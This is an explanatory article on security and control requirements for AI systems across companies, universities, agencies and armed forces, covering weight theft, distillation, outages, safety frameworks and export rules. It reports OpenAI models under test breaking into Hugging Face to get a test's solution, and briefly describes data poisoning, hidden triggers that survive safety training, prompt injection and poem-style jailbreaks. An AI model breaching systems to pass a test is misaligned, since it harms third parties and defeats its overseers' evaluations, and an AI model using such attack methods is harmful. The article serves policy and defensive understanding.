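# Security requirements for AI systems across commercial, academic, governmental and military users

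## What has to be protected, for whom and from whom

Security requirements for AI systems are rules for protecting a model, its data and the computers that run it from theft, tampering, disclosure or interruption. Companies, universities, civilian government agencies and armed forces all set such rules, often for the same few products, because the leading models are general-purpose. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and that organisations often adapt to their own field. For example, the same model can draft a retailer's advertising and summarise intelligence reports.

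The same organisations also set control requirements, which are rules about what people may use a model for and who may restrict, alter, update or withdraw it. One contract may contain both kinds of rule, but they guard against different things.

### What an attacker can steal, alter or stop

The core of a modern AI system is a file of numbers called the model weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's output fits the training examples. The trained model then produces every answer by passing the user's text through the weights, layer by layer. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, puts the cost of the initial training in the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model, or adjusting it with a little more training, costs far less. This difference makes the weights worth stealing, because anyone with a copy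 and enough computing power can run the model without having paid to train it.

Developers gather much of their training data from web crawls, image libraries and scanned books, so strangers created it and some can still change it. The data may also contain personal details that the model later outputs. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence agency, describes one such leak in guidance written with agencies from ten other countries. In work published in November 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, and it began to output memorised training text, including personal information.

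Code and design knowledge need protection even when the model weights are secure. In early 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed their technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the company told its staff and board but not the public, reasoning that the intruder had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to have no government ties. Insiders can also steal this kind of knowledge. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

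Users' own prompts and uploaded documents also need protection, since they can hold medical histories, bank statements or unpublished research, and providers frequently store them. The model's outputs are valuable to its maker too, because a competitor can collect them in bulk and use them to train its own model, which engineers call distillation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, put the scale at billions of tokens (word fragments) over millions of interactions with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation needs only ordinary access to a model, not a copy of its weights. Rescorla doubts that providers can screen it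 all out. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, attributed over 3 million exchanges to Moonshot, a small number compared with the 2 billion queries that OpenAI reportedly answered every day in 2025.

The tools and permissions that people give to AI agents also need protection. An agent is a model that can act through software, such as by reading a calendar, sending email or running commands on a computer. A program that Rescorla calls the agent wrapper sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. If the model's reply names a tool, the wrapper runs it and returns the result to the model without notifying the user. This repeats until the model gives an ordinary answer. Anyone who can influence the model's text can therefore influence its actions, which use the user's passwords and access rights.

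Many weaknesses in these parts are common to all software. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), an assessment for the British government, counts a weakness as specific to AI only if it would not exist without AI. Real attacks mix the two kinds. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder got in during July 2026 through a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the code that processed it, then collected credentials and reached several internal clusters over a weekend. The flaws were conventional, but few businesses outside AI would have left this way in open, because few others routinely process strangers' datasets.

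### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort these harms by the property the system loses. One such property is confidentiality, which means only authorized people can read something. An intruder who copies a company's model weights breaches confidentiality, even though the company's own copy still works and its customers notice nothing. Changing passwords afterwards has no effect on the stolen copy.

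Integrity means that the system still does what its owner intended, because nobody has tampered with it or with what goes into it. Data poisoning attacks integrity during training. An attacker plants material in the training data so that the model learns a false pattern, or a hidden trigger phrase that changes its behaviour. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of an attacker who buys web domains that a published dataset links to and replaces their content. Rescorla cites an experiment by Souly and colleagues (2025) in which only 250 planted examples were enough.

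Prompt injection attacks integrity while the model is in use. A language model receives the user's instructions and the material it should work on as one stream of text, so it can follow a sentence in an email or a web page as if the user had written it. In 2025 Lin found 18 scientific papers containing hidden instructions that asked AI reviewers for a favourable review. Rescorla judges that nobody yet knows a robust defence against prompt injection.

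One attack can violate more than one security property. If planted text makes an email agent forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the attack has compromised the agent's integrity and, through it, the mailbox's confidentiality.

Availability means that the system works when people need it, and it can be lost without an attack. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down on the morning of 3 September 2026. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that three outages at once are uncommon, though single outages happen often. The outages affected programmers' tools as well as chat, and Grok was down for three hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and the companies' explanations did not establish a common cause. While the outages overlapped, a customer who relied on one of the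 three services would have got little help from keeping another as a backup.

Enemy attacks can cause the same loss. Amazon said in March 2026 that Iranian drones had directly struck two of its cloud data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. The fences, cameras and access checks that usually protect a data centre from intruders on the ground do not stop drones.

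### Why a secure system can still be out of control

Vassilev and colleagues list a further aim of attacks on generative AI, misuse enablement, which means getting around the technical restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's use. It needs its own category because the attacker may be a paying customer with a valid login who reads nothing secret, damages nothing and interrupts nobody. The attack defeats a safeguard, meaning training, filtering or monitoring that should stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Users call this a jailbreak, and it can be very simple. Rescorla mentions researchers who got past the safeguards of various models by rewriting the forbidden request as a poem.

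A system can meet its security requirements and still fail its control requirements. For example, a company may keep its weights safe from intruders and its service always running, yet its chatbot will write a fraudster's phishing email if he asks for it as a scene in a novel. A company may also enforce every limit on use that it has promised and still lose its weights to a thief, who can then retrain the model to drop its safeguards. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, make this difference even clearer. A user can run one in a locked room under excellent security, but the maker cannot recall it, monitor it or hold anyone to a limit.

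The two kinds of requirement conflicted in the Hugging Face intrusion. The company's investigators wanted to use frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, to analyse the attacker's commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Five days after Hugging Face published its account, OpenAI announced that the attacker had been a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the models had been trying to obtain the solution to an internal test, for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards. The attacker was therefore less restricted by safeguards than the investigators were. The list of possible attackers now also has to include an AI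 system under test with no malicious person behind it.

Disputes over control can arise without a breach. In early 2026 Fox News mentioned reported tensions between Anthropic and the Pentagon over how the armed forces may use Anthropic's models, a dispute that better protection for the weights would not have settled.

### Four groups of users, and the ground they share

Commercial developers and their business customers want AI products that earn money, so those products have to stay available, keep customers' data private and resist copying by rivals. University researchers want findings that others can check, so they ask for permission to inspect models, modify them and publish the results. A civilian agency may use AI to help decide on benefits, taxes or permits for people who cannot go to another provider, and it has to answer to courts and auditors for the results. Armed forces and intelligence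 agencies need systems that keep working and protect secrets when a capable enemy attacks them. The likely adversary depends on the user's goal. Developers worry about rival firms much more than armies do, while civilian agencies routinely face fraudsters seeking benefit records.

The groups share suppliers, buildings and sometimes staff. One company may sell the same model to all four. A university with a defence contract may have to follow military rules in one laboratory while the laboratory next door publishes everything. Kahn writes that the boundary between commercial cloud computing and military operations "has largely vanished". The Pentagon's cloud and command networks run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps, and the US military runs Claude on Amazon's cloud for some intelligence work. Iran's Fars News Agency said that the Bahrain site was a deliberate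 target because of such military links. Amazon declined to comment, and whether the strikes affected any US military computing is unknown. Even so, a bank that rents space in such a data centre is exposed to attacks aimed at the military users there.

### Whom the user must trust: hosted and local models

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, which the user reaches over a network, while a locally run model runs on machines the user controls. Switching between them changes whom the user depends on.

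| What the user needs | With a hosted model, the user relies on | With a locally run model, the user relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Private prompts and documents | The provider's honesty and its defences | The user's own staff and systems, and any contractor who handles the data |
| Sound answers | The provider, who can change the model at any time | Whoever trained the model, though the user can test a fixed copy |
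| Service when needed | The provider, its data centres and the network in between | The user's own hardware and engineers |
| Limits on misuse | The provider's safeguards | The user's own rules, because whoever runs the model can leave out its filters |

Even an honest provider may have to hand over data. Rescorla notes that a court ordered OpenAI to disclose more than 20 million chat logs in its litigation with the *New York Times*. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to find out where their data will travel, whether the provider will retrain its model on what they type, what happens to the data when the contract ends and how much uptime the provider has promised. A contract can settle all of this, but the customer has no real way of checking that the provider keeps to it.

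Hugging Face got around the problem by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The work took hours instead of the days it says would be usual, and the attacker's data and the credentials in the log stayed in house. Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.2, is one of the six companies that the US agencies accused of distillation two months later. Hugging Face did not have to trust Z.AI with any data, but it did have to trust whatever Z.AI had trained into the weights, because nobody can tell by reading a model's weights whether they contain a hidden bad behaviour. Testing gives only limited assurance, since a model could behave well in tests and badly in use. Vassilev and colleagues cite hidden triggers that survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training. Hugging Face also had the necessary hardware and engineers, which a town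 council or a small college may not have.

Running a model locally does not always remove the need to trust outsiders. Rescorla gives the example of software that transcribes medical appointments, which involves the patient, the clinic, the transcription company, the model's maker and the supplier of the records system. If the transcription company runs its model locally, the maker no longer sees the patient's words, but the transcription company, which the patient did not choose, still does. When a maker installs a closed model on a customer's network, the maker must also trust the customer to protect the weights.

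The four groups disagree on five questions:

- How strong an attacker should a system withstand? RAND, a US research organisation, grades the protection of weights on a scale from amateurs (SL1) to the most capable states (SL5).
- Who decides what a model may do once its maker has delivered it?
- Do researchers need the weights themselves, or can they do their work with narrower access?
- Who checks that a system meets its requirements: the supplier, the customer or somebody independent of both?
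- Can one standard serve all four groups? Computer scientists were already comparing commercial with military security in 1987, and NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) is a current project to write overlays, published sets of changes that adapt a common set of protective measures to one kind of system or user.

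## What commercial developers ask for

Commercial developers want to protect their products without slowing development. A company recovers the cost of training a model only while customers have to come to it, and a rival that obtains the weights or learns the training methods can take those customers. Leaked documents and long outages also drive customers to competitors. Developers therefore have strong reasons of their own to guard their weights, trade secrets and customer data and to keep their services running.

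Commercial developers also have reasons to resist security measures whose drawbacks outweigh their benefits. Researchers work with the model weights every day, so barriers that slow a thief also slow them. In October 2024 Anthropic published the security controls it planned for its more dangerous models. To get temporary access to the weights, an employee would need a hardware key, a stated justification and a colleague's approval. Staff computers would run only approved software. A single request may take minutes, but the delays add up in a laboratory that runs experiments all day.

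Containing the models themselves also takes computing power and time. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A developer that takes on such overhead and delays will release its models later than rivals that do not.

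### Matching protection to capability

Developers propose to match a model's protection to the danger it poses. Several have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. This approach lets them delay strict security measures until the theft of a model could do serious harm.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. It recommends a security level for each, following the goals of RAND's scale but not its detailed lists of measures. DeepMind's own addition, Level 2+, starts from SL2 and adds defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These defences include background checks, reviews of training data for tampering and an incident team on duty around the clock.

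| What the model can do | Recommended level | DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Theft could be highly damaging, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Give enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ | States may want the model, but defenders can adapt, so stricter security is probably not worth its cost to innovation |
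| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes matters | 2+ | The harm comes more slowly and society can defend itself |
| Speed up AI development well beyond historical rates | 3 | A thief could build more powerful models, but the speed-up also depends on systems around the model |
| Fully automate any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | 4 | Theft could be catastrophic, which justifies substantial costs to innovation |

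DeepMind does not quantify the harm to innovation, so outsiders cannot check how it made the trade-off. Two of the arguments also look weak. The argument about weapons assumes that whoever steals the model will use it, but a skilled thief could instead publish the weights for an amateur to download. The argument about cyberattacks assumes that defenders adapt in time, whereas Rescorla judges that the current situation favours attackers and may do so for a while. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that its model Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Someone who stole such a model could start using it the same day, while the owners of vulnerable software would still have to write and install fixes.

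The levels are recommendations, and Google DeepMind says its actual security may commonly exceed them. Weaker protection is also adequate under the framework if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes level 2+ but criticises the reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

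### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ widely. One threshold covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models have security roughly in line with SL4. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3, the package of measures it already uses, to a wider range of cases. Since May 2025, the security part of ASL-3 has not covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that dangerous users were more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal one.

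Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to adequate protection whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026. Its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, cited RAND's judgement that robust protection against states is not currently possible and will need help from national security agencies. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic now plans to pursue ambitious security research and to keep central logs of all critical development work. AI would search these logs for signs of misconduct by staff or by other AI systems. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go further and include controls that even a company's chief executive could not easily bypass.

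OpenAI lists the same security controls for all its frontier models and has no comparable series of security levels. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law, describes a single security programme for model weights, training data and customer data. The company encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access, logs that access and screens its staff. The framework sorts dangerous abilities into tiers, but these guide decisions about release and safeguards. It does not specify how capable a thief the security controls should stop.

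OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* links protection to capability. OpenAI will not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model has "Critical" capability, OpenAI must also reduce the risks during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that High capability in biology and chemistry triggers security controls, but that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capability. OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework when it designated Astra as its first model with Critical capability, in cyberattacks.

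### Why companies do not want to be strict alone

All three developers make some of their promises depend on what their rivals do. Google DeepMind says the whole field must adopt level 4 and that its recommendations have "limited social utility" otherwise. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause and others do not, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

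In a hypothetical example, companies A and B have equally dangerous models, and one thief wants a copy of either. Each year the thief has a 20% chance of getting past ordinary security and a 2% chance of getting past strict security. A theft would do $10 billion of harm to the public.

- If both companies have ordinary security, the expected harm is 20% of $10 billion, or $2 billion.
- If only A is strict, the thief goes to B and the expected harm is still $2 billion. A has spent $300 million, mostly in sales lost to B while its own releases were late.
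- If both are strict, the expected harm falls to $200 million. Each company now pays only $50 million, because neither gains customers from the other's delays.

The second result depends on the thief being able to switch. Suppose there are two thieves, each with an accomplice at a different company. With ordinary security at both companies, the chance that at least one thief succeeds is 36%. If only A is strict, it is about 22%. If a second stolen copy adds no further harm, A's $300 million now prevents about $1.4 billion of expected harm without B's cooperation. Real attackers probably include some who can switch and some who can't, so strict security at a single company is worth more than DeepMind's wording suggests.

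Critics can also object that the company pays for security while other people bear much of the harm from a theft. Suppose that in the first example, with one thief, losing its weights would cost a company $400 million. If both companies become strict, each one's own risk falls from 10% to 1%, which is worth $36 million to a company that pays $50 million for it. The public would gain $1.8 billion, but neither company has a financial reason to agree, even with the problem of competition solved.

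Developers can reply that they already have good reason to protect the weights, which are among their most valuable property. That is true, but it justifies spending only up to what the company itself would lose if the weights were stolen. Their better reply is that they want rules for every developer. Anthropic says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. In saying so, Anthropic concedes much of the objection, because it accepts that voluntary promises will not be enough.

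Until such rules exist, Anthropic offers conditional commitments. It will delay its own work until its protection is good enough if it is clearly ahead in developing a model that can automate AI research, or if all its competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. Promises to match competitors are also weak because two developers that each promise to be as secure as the other can both keep ordinary security indefinitely without breaking their word. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

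Protection is uneven partly because much of it is optional. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but they report that most risk management remains voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions have turned some practices into law. Several companies chose to add safeguards that year after tests could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons.

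Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap using known methods. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may protect its weights better or worse than its framework suggests. They also predate the 2026 versions from Anthropic and DeepMind.

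The law adds some pressure. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. That fine is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and a company can reduce its exposure to fines by making fewer commitments in its framework.

### Copying a model through its answers

Protecting a model's weights does not prevent distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The new model, called the student, acquires some of the original's ability at much lower cost. Developers distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when competitors distill those models against the terms of use.

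A single request used to copy a model can look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The attacker may train a student model directly on the answers, or use the original model to write tens of thousands of practice tasks for the student model.

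Answers that include the model's reasoning are especially valuable. Many current models work through a problem in text before they answer, and OpenAI shows users only a summary of this text. To test the difference, OpenAI trained one copy of a base model on full reasoning from an Astra-level model and another on the summaries and final answers. The copy trained on full reasoning generally scored much higher on cybersecurity tests, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's findings.

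Copiers have targeted this hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that the company traced back to the first week of July 2026. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the model to reproduce the reasoning that OpenAI withholds, without breaking its encryption or entering a database. OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI but, as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, offered no hard evidence.

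Companies responded in 2026 with technical measures and lobbying. In February, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). By November, 新智元 reported, OpenAI was closing thousands or tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week and asking Congress for legislation and tighter export controls. OpenAI said it wanted to leave copiers with less material and make copying slower and more expensive.

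That modest aim fits the tactics described in the advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), which accused six Chinese developers of copying. According to the advisory, the copiers spread their requests over several providers, buy access through resellers that hide the copiers' location, and switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one.

Distillation troubles developers more than most other users because developers lose sales to the copies. A university loses nothing when someone copies a model it studies, and a welfare agency's records remain just as safe. Both may even benefit from a cheaper rival product. Armed forces have more reason to care. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, argues that distillation lets Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models and could help China's security services.

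OpenAI also argues that a copied model can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. This safety argument is strongest for the most capable models. In October 2024 Anthropic removed protection against distillation from the security standard for its less dangerous models, reasoning that their capabilities were not yet potentially harmful. Copying can still cause commercial losses for the developer of any model good enough to sell.

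### What business customers ask of developers

A business that buys access to a model needs protection from the developer's mistakes. A bank that sends customer records to a hosted model is still responsible for protecting them, but it cannot inspect the developer's computers. Independent audits partly make up for this. OpenAI holds a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. It also undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time.

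These audits are only indirect evidence of what customers want, because they do not show how many customers insist on them or would pay for more. They also apply to cloud suppliers in general. The bank can use them to check whether OpenAI manages access as it promised, but not whether OpenAI could protect the weights from an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

Liability terms settle who pays when something goes wrong. Stelling and colleagues point out that businesses building products on frontier models may inherit legal and operational risks from the developer. They also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions. A customer relying on one of these promises therefore has reason to ask for firmer wording and a stated remedy in the contract.

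Limits on data retention are harder to agree on. Customers have good reason to want their prompts deleted quickly, because a developer cannot leak records it no longer holds or hand them over to a court. But developers need records to detect misuse. A developer that deletes every prompt within a day may miss a distillation campaign spread over several weeks. By April 2026, Anthropic had completed an internal study of how changes to its retention policies could improve its safeguards.

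## What universities and independent researchers ask for

Universities also buy access to hosted models, and they want the same privacy and uptime as any other customer. But checking a research result often requires the code, the data and sometimes the model itself, so researchers have to share work that a company would usually keep private. They therefore ask for strict rules on the few things that must stay secret and freedom to share everything else.

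### Why researchers want to work in the open

An AI experiment is hard to repeat if only one small group knows exactly what it did. Fleming, Hackett and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* that even a well-funded theoretical physics team may be just a professor, a postdoctoral researcher and several students. They want physicists to pool records of how AI agents tackle problems, including prompts, generated code, failures and human corrections. Physicists could then use shared tests to find out which models are good enough for which tasks. But pooling creates a security risk, because one intruder could take unpublished ideas from many groups at once.

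Outsiders also find flaws that developers miss. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) summarises a workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials. It explains that weaknesses in AI models are hard to predict because they come from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, and that testing the full range of possible inputs is difficult. More people trying different attacks will cover more of that range. In June 2026, for example, a report from Amazon described a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic disputed its severity but trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

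University groups often include students and visitors from many countries who share computers. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* lists access to controlled source code as an example, but notes that most university research involves no deemed exports. Where the law does apply, a professor may need a government licence before a foreign student can work on the same files as other students.

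### When export controls leave research alone

Most American research avoids this problem through an exemption for "fundamental research". The Reagan administration set out the principle in 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189. The government would leave the results of openly published science unrestricted as far as possible and classify whatever it needed to keep secret. *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the directive as still current but under pressure.

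The Commerce Department's regulations exempt technology or software that results from research if the researchers intend to publish it, if people in the field ordinarily publish such results, and if the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The definition of exempt research in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) does not mention universities, so independent researchers who publish their work can qualify too.

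According to the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions*, a university loses the exemption if it accepts a contract clause that bars foreign participants or lets the sponsor approve publications. A professor's private confidentiality agreement with the sponsor has the same effect, even if the contract does not mention it. COGR (2025), an association of research universities, warns that the exemption also stops applying when open research turns into a commercial product. The separate export rules for military technology contain a similar exemption, which Oklahoma State University says researchers lose if they accept limits on publication.

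The exemption covers what research produces, but not everything researchers use. SLAC's *Fundamental Research*, guidance from a national laboratory at Stanford, notes that controlled technology stays controlled when someone releases it to researchers for their work. This limit could have mattered a great deal for AI after 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees in the United States, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not screen out foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

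The legal basis for this order was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also questions whether access to a hosted model fits the legal definition of an export. The department lifted the order on 30 June. If it treats remote access as an export again, a laboratory's freedom to publish will probably not give its foreign students access to a controlled model.

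### What restricted data and federal grants add

Controlled unclassified information is US government information that is not secret but that rules require to be protected. A laboratory in any field must protect such information once it accepts it under a contract. Stanford points its researchers to NIST SP 800-171, the standard for protecting this information outside government, and to the Pentagon's contractor certification scheme, which the Pentagon began writing into contracts in November 2025. The standard applies to the systems that handle the information, so a university can keep the restricted work on a few machines and leave the rest of the campus open. Penn State has done this with LionSHIELD, a closed server that it describes in *Town hall discusses research security, global collaboration in a shifting world* (2026).

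Research security rules come with federal grants and deal mainly with people and partnerships. A university that receives more than $50 million a year in federal research money must run a programme covering cybersecurity, foreign travel, staff training and export controls. BakerHostetler's *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline* explains that each funding agency sets its own start date and then gives universities up to 18 months to comply, so deadlines run from mid-2026 into 2027. A university that wrongly certifies its programme may face a claim for defrauding the government. In September 2025 COGR still listed the programme's cybersecurity standards as pending, so universities had to plan without knowing what the standards would require.

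Some funders also require individual researchers to take security training. The National Science Foundation has done so since October 2025 and the National Institutes of Health since May 2026, according to George Washington University's *Research Security Training*. NASA's *Research Security Training Requirement for Federal Financial Assistance Funding* (2026) set August 2026 as the start date for its requirement.

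Congress has blocked a much broader change until 11 December 2026. The White House Office of Management and Budget and 41 other agencies proposed new rules for federal grants on 29 May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The rules would bar the use of grants for collaboration with "countries of concern", according to the law firm Akin Gump. They would also limit spending on publication and require agency approval for conference costs, according to AABB's *OMB Proposes Major Changes to Federal Grant-making Rules* (2026). AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, a campaign page by biologists who oppose the rules, warns that other agencies are already writing parts of them into their own policies.

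Universities object mainly to the breadth of security rules. Andrew Read, who leads research at Penn State, supports export controls and checks on high-risk partners, but argues that requiring federal approval for nearly every element of a project would also delay harmless collaborations.

### One laboratory before and after defence money

A hypothetical laboratory has a professor, a postdoctoral researcher and six students, four of them foreign. It fine-tunes an open-weight model on public aircraft manuals to answer mechanics' questions. The Pentagon then offers a grant for the same open research, and later a contract that includes real maintenance records, which are controlled unclassified information.

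| | Public manuals, no defence money | Pentagon grant for open research | Contract with restricted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing | The professor chooses the team | The Pentagon also reviews senior members' foreign ties | Only people whom the contract allows may see the records |
| Computers | The shared university cluster | The same cluster, unless it includes equipment from a prohibited supplier | A closed system that meets SP 800-171 |
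| Publication | Paper, code and tuned weights | Paper, code and tuned weights | Papers after any review the contract requires; no records, and probably no weights |
| Cost | Computing and salaries | Disclosure forms and perhaps lost partnerships | A closed system, compliance staff and delays |

Export rules hardly affect the laboratory at first. Even the January 2025 rule restricting exports of model weights exempted open-weight models, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes. The Trump administration does not enforce that rule.

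The grant leaves the laboratory free to publish but restricts its choice of partners. The Pentagon's 2026 decision matrix, a guide for officials who review research proposals, prohibits funding for fundamental research done with any organisation on certain government lists, or with its equipment. Officials also look back over five years. If the professor recently co-wrote a paper with someone at a listed institution, the Pentagon will require measures to reduce the risk but should not reject the proposal for that reason alone. The matrix does not define "equipment", so if the maker of the open-weight model is on one of the lists, the professor should ask whether downloaded weights count before spending the money.

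Using the restricted records has far more consequences. If the contract bars foreigners, four students cannot take part and the project loses its exemption from export controls. The laboratory would also have to treat the tuned weights as restricted unless it could show that they reveal nothing from the records, because the model might output parts it has memorised. The earlier model, trained only on public manuals, can stay public if the team keeps the two projects separate.

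The closed system is expensive mainly because much of its cost is fixed. If it cost $400,000 a year to run, a university with 20 restricted projects could charge each one $20,000, but a university with one project would have to cover the full $400,000. Shared systems such as Penn State's therefore make sense for large universities, while a small college may have to turn the contract down.

### Do open laboratories make theft easy?

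Critics in Congress think universities have been careless with taxpayer-funded research. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said partnerships with entities linked to the Chinese Communist Party and army "present undeniable national security risks". Mayer Brown describes a case in which members of Congress drew attention to a professor who had written roughly 58 papers with US Energy Department support. Of these, 31 had co-authors at a Chinese research centre on a US export blacklist.

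The numbers are evidence of close collaboration but not of theft, since anyone can read the papers. The critics' better argument is that people who work together for years also share things they don't publish, such as failed experiments, code and practical skill, and a military laboratory could use all of these.

In August 2026 the Pentagon acted on these worries by ordering 30 universities to audit their ties with foreign "entities of concern" by the end of the month and end problematic partnerships, or lose eligibility for future federal research funding. Physics World reported that such a loss could close whole research groups or departments. The Pentagon did not disclose why it had picked those 30, according to DefenseScoop. Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that universities were cutting the ties by October, and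 the Pentagon counted more than 80 actions connected with ending partnerships. That figure measures compliance but not how much theft the audits prevented, and universities that feared for their funding had reason to drop harmless partnerships too.

Evidence about the computers themselves is weaker than evidence about partnerships. Read told Penn State's researchers that federal research security rules and policies had grown by 172% in ten years, but this is a count of rules, not break-ins. The first national survey of research security at American universities was not funded until September 2026. Individual incidents do show how sharing can spread a problem. In May 2020 intruders used stolen logins to enter academic supercomputers in several European countries, and the University of Edinburgh had to take its national machine offline. Scientists often have accounts at several centres, so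 one stolen password can give an intruder access to more than one of them.

The risk of theft also depends on what a laboratory holds. A group that publishes its data, code and weights has little left to steal except unfinished work and computing time. The case for strict protection is strong for groups that hold a company's closed weights or the government's restricted records, because they have much more to lose. Whether researchers need closed weights at all is a separate dispute.

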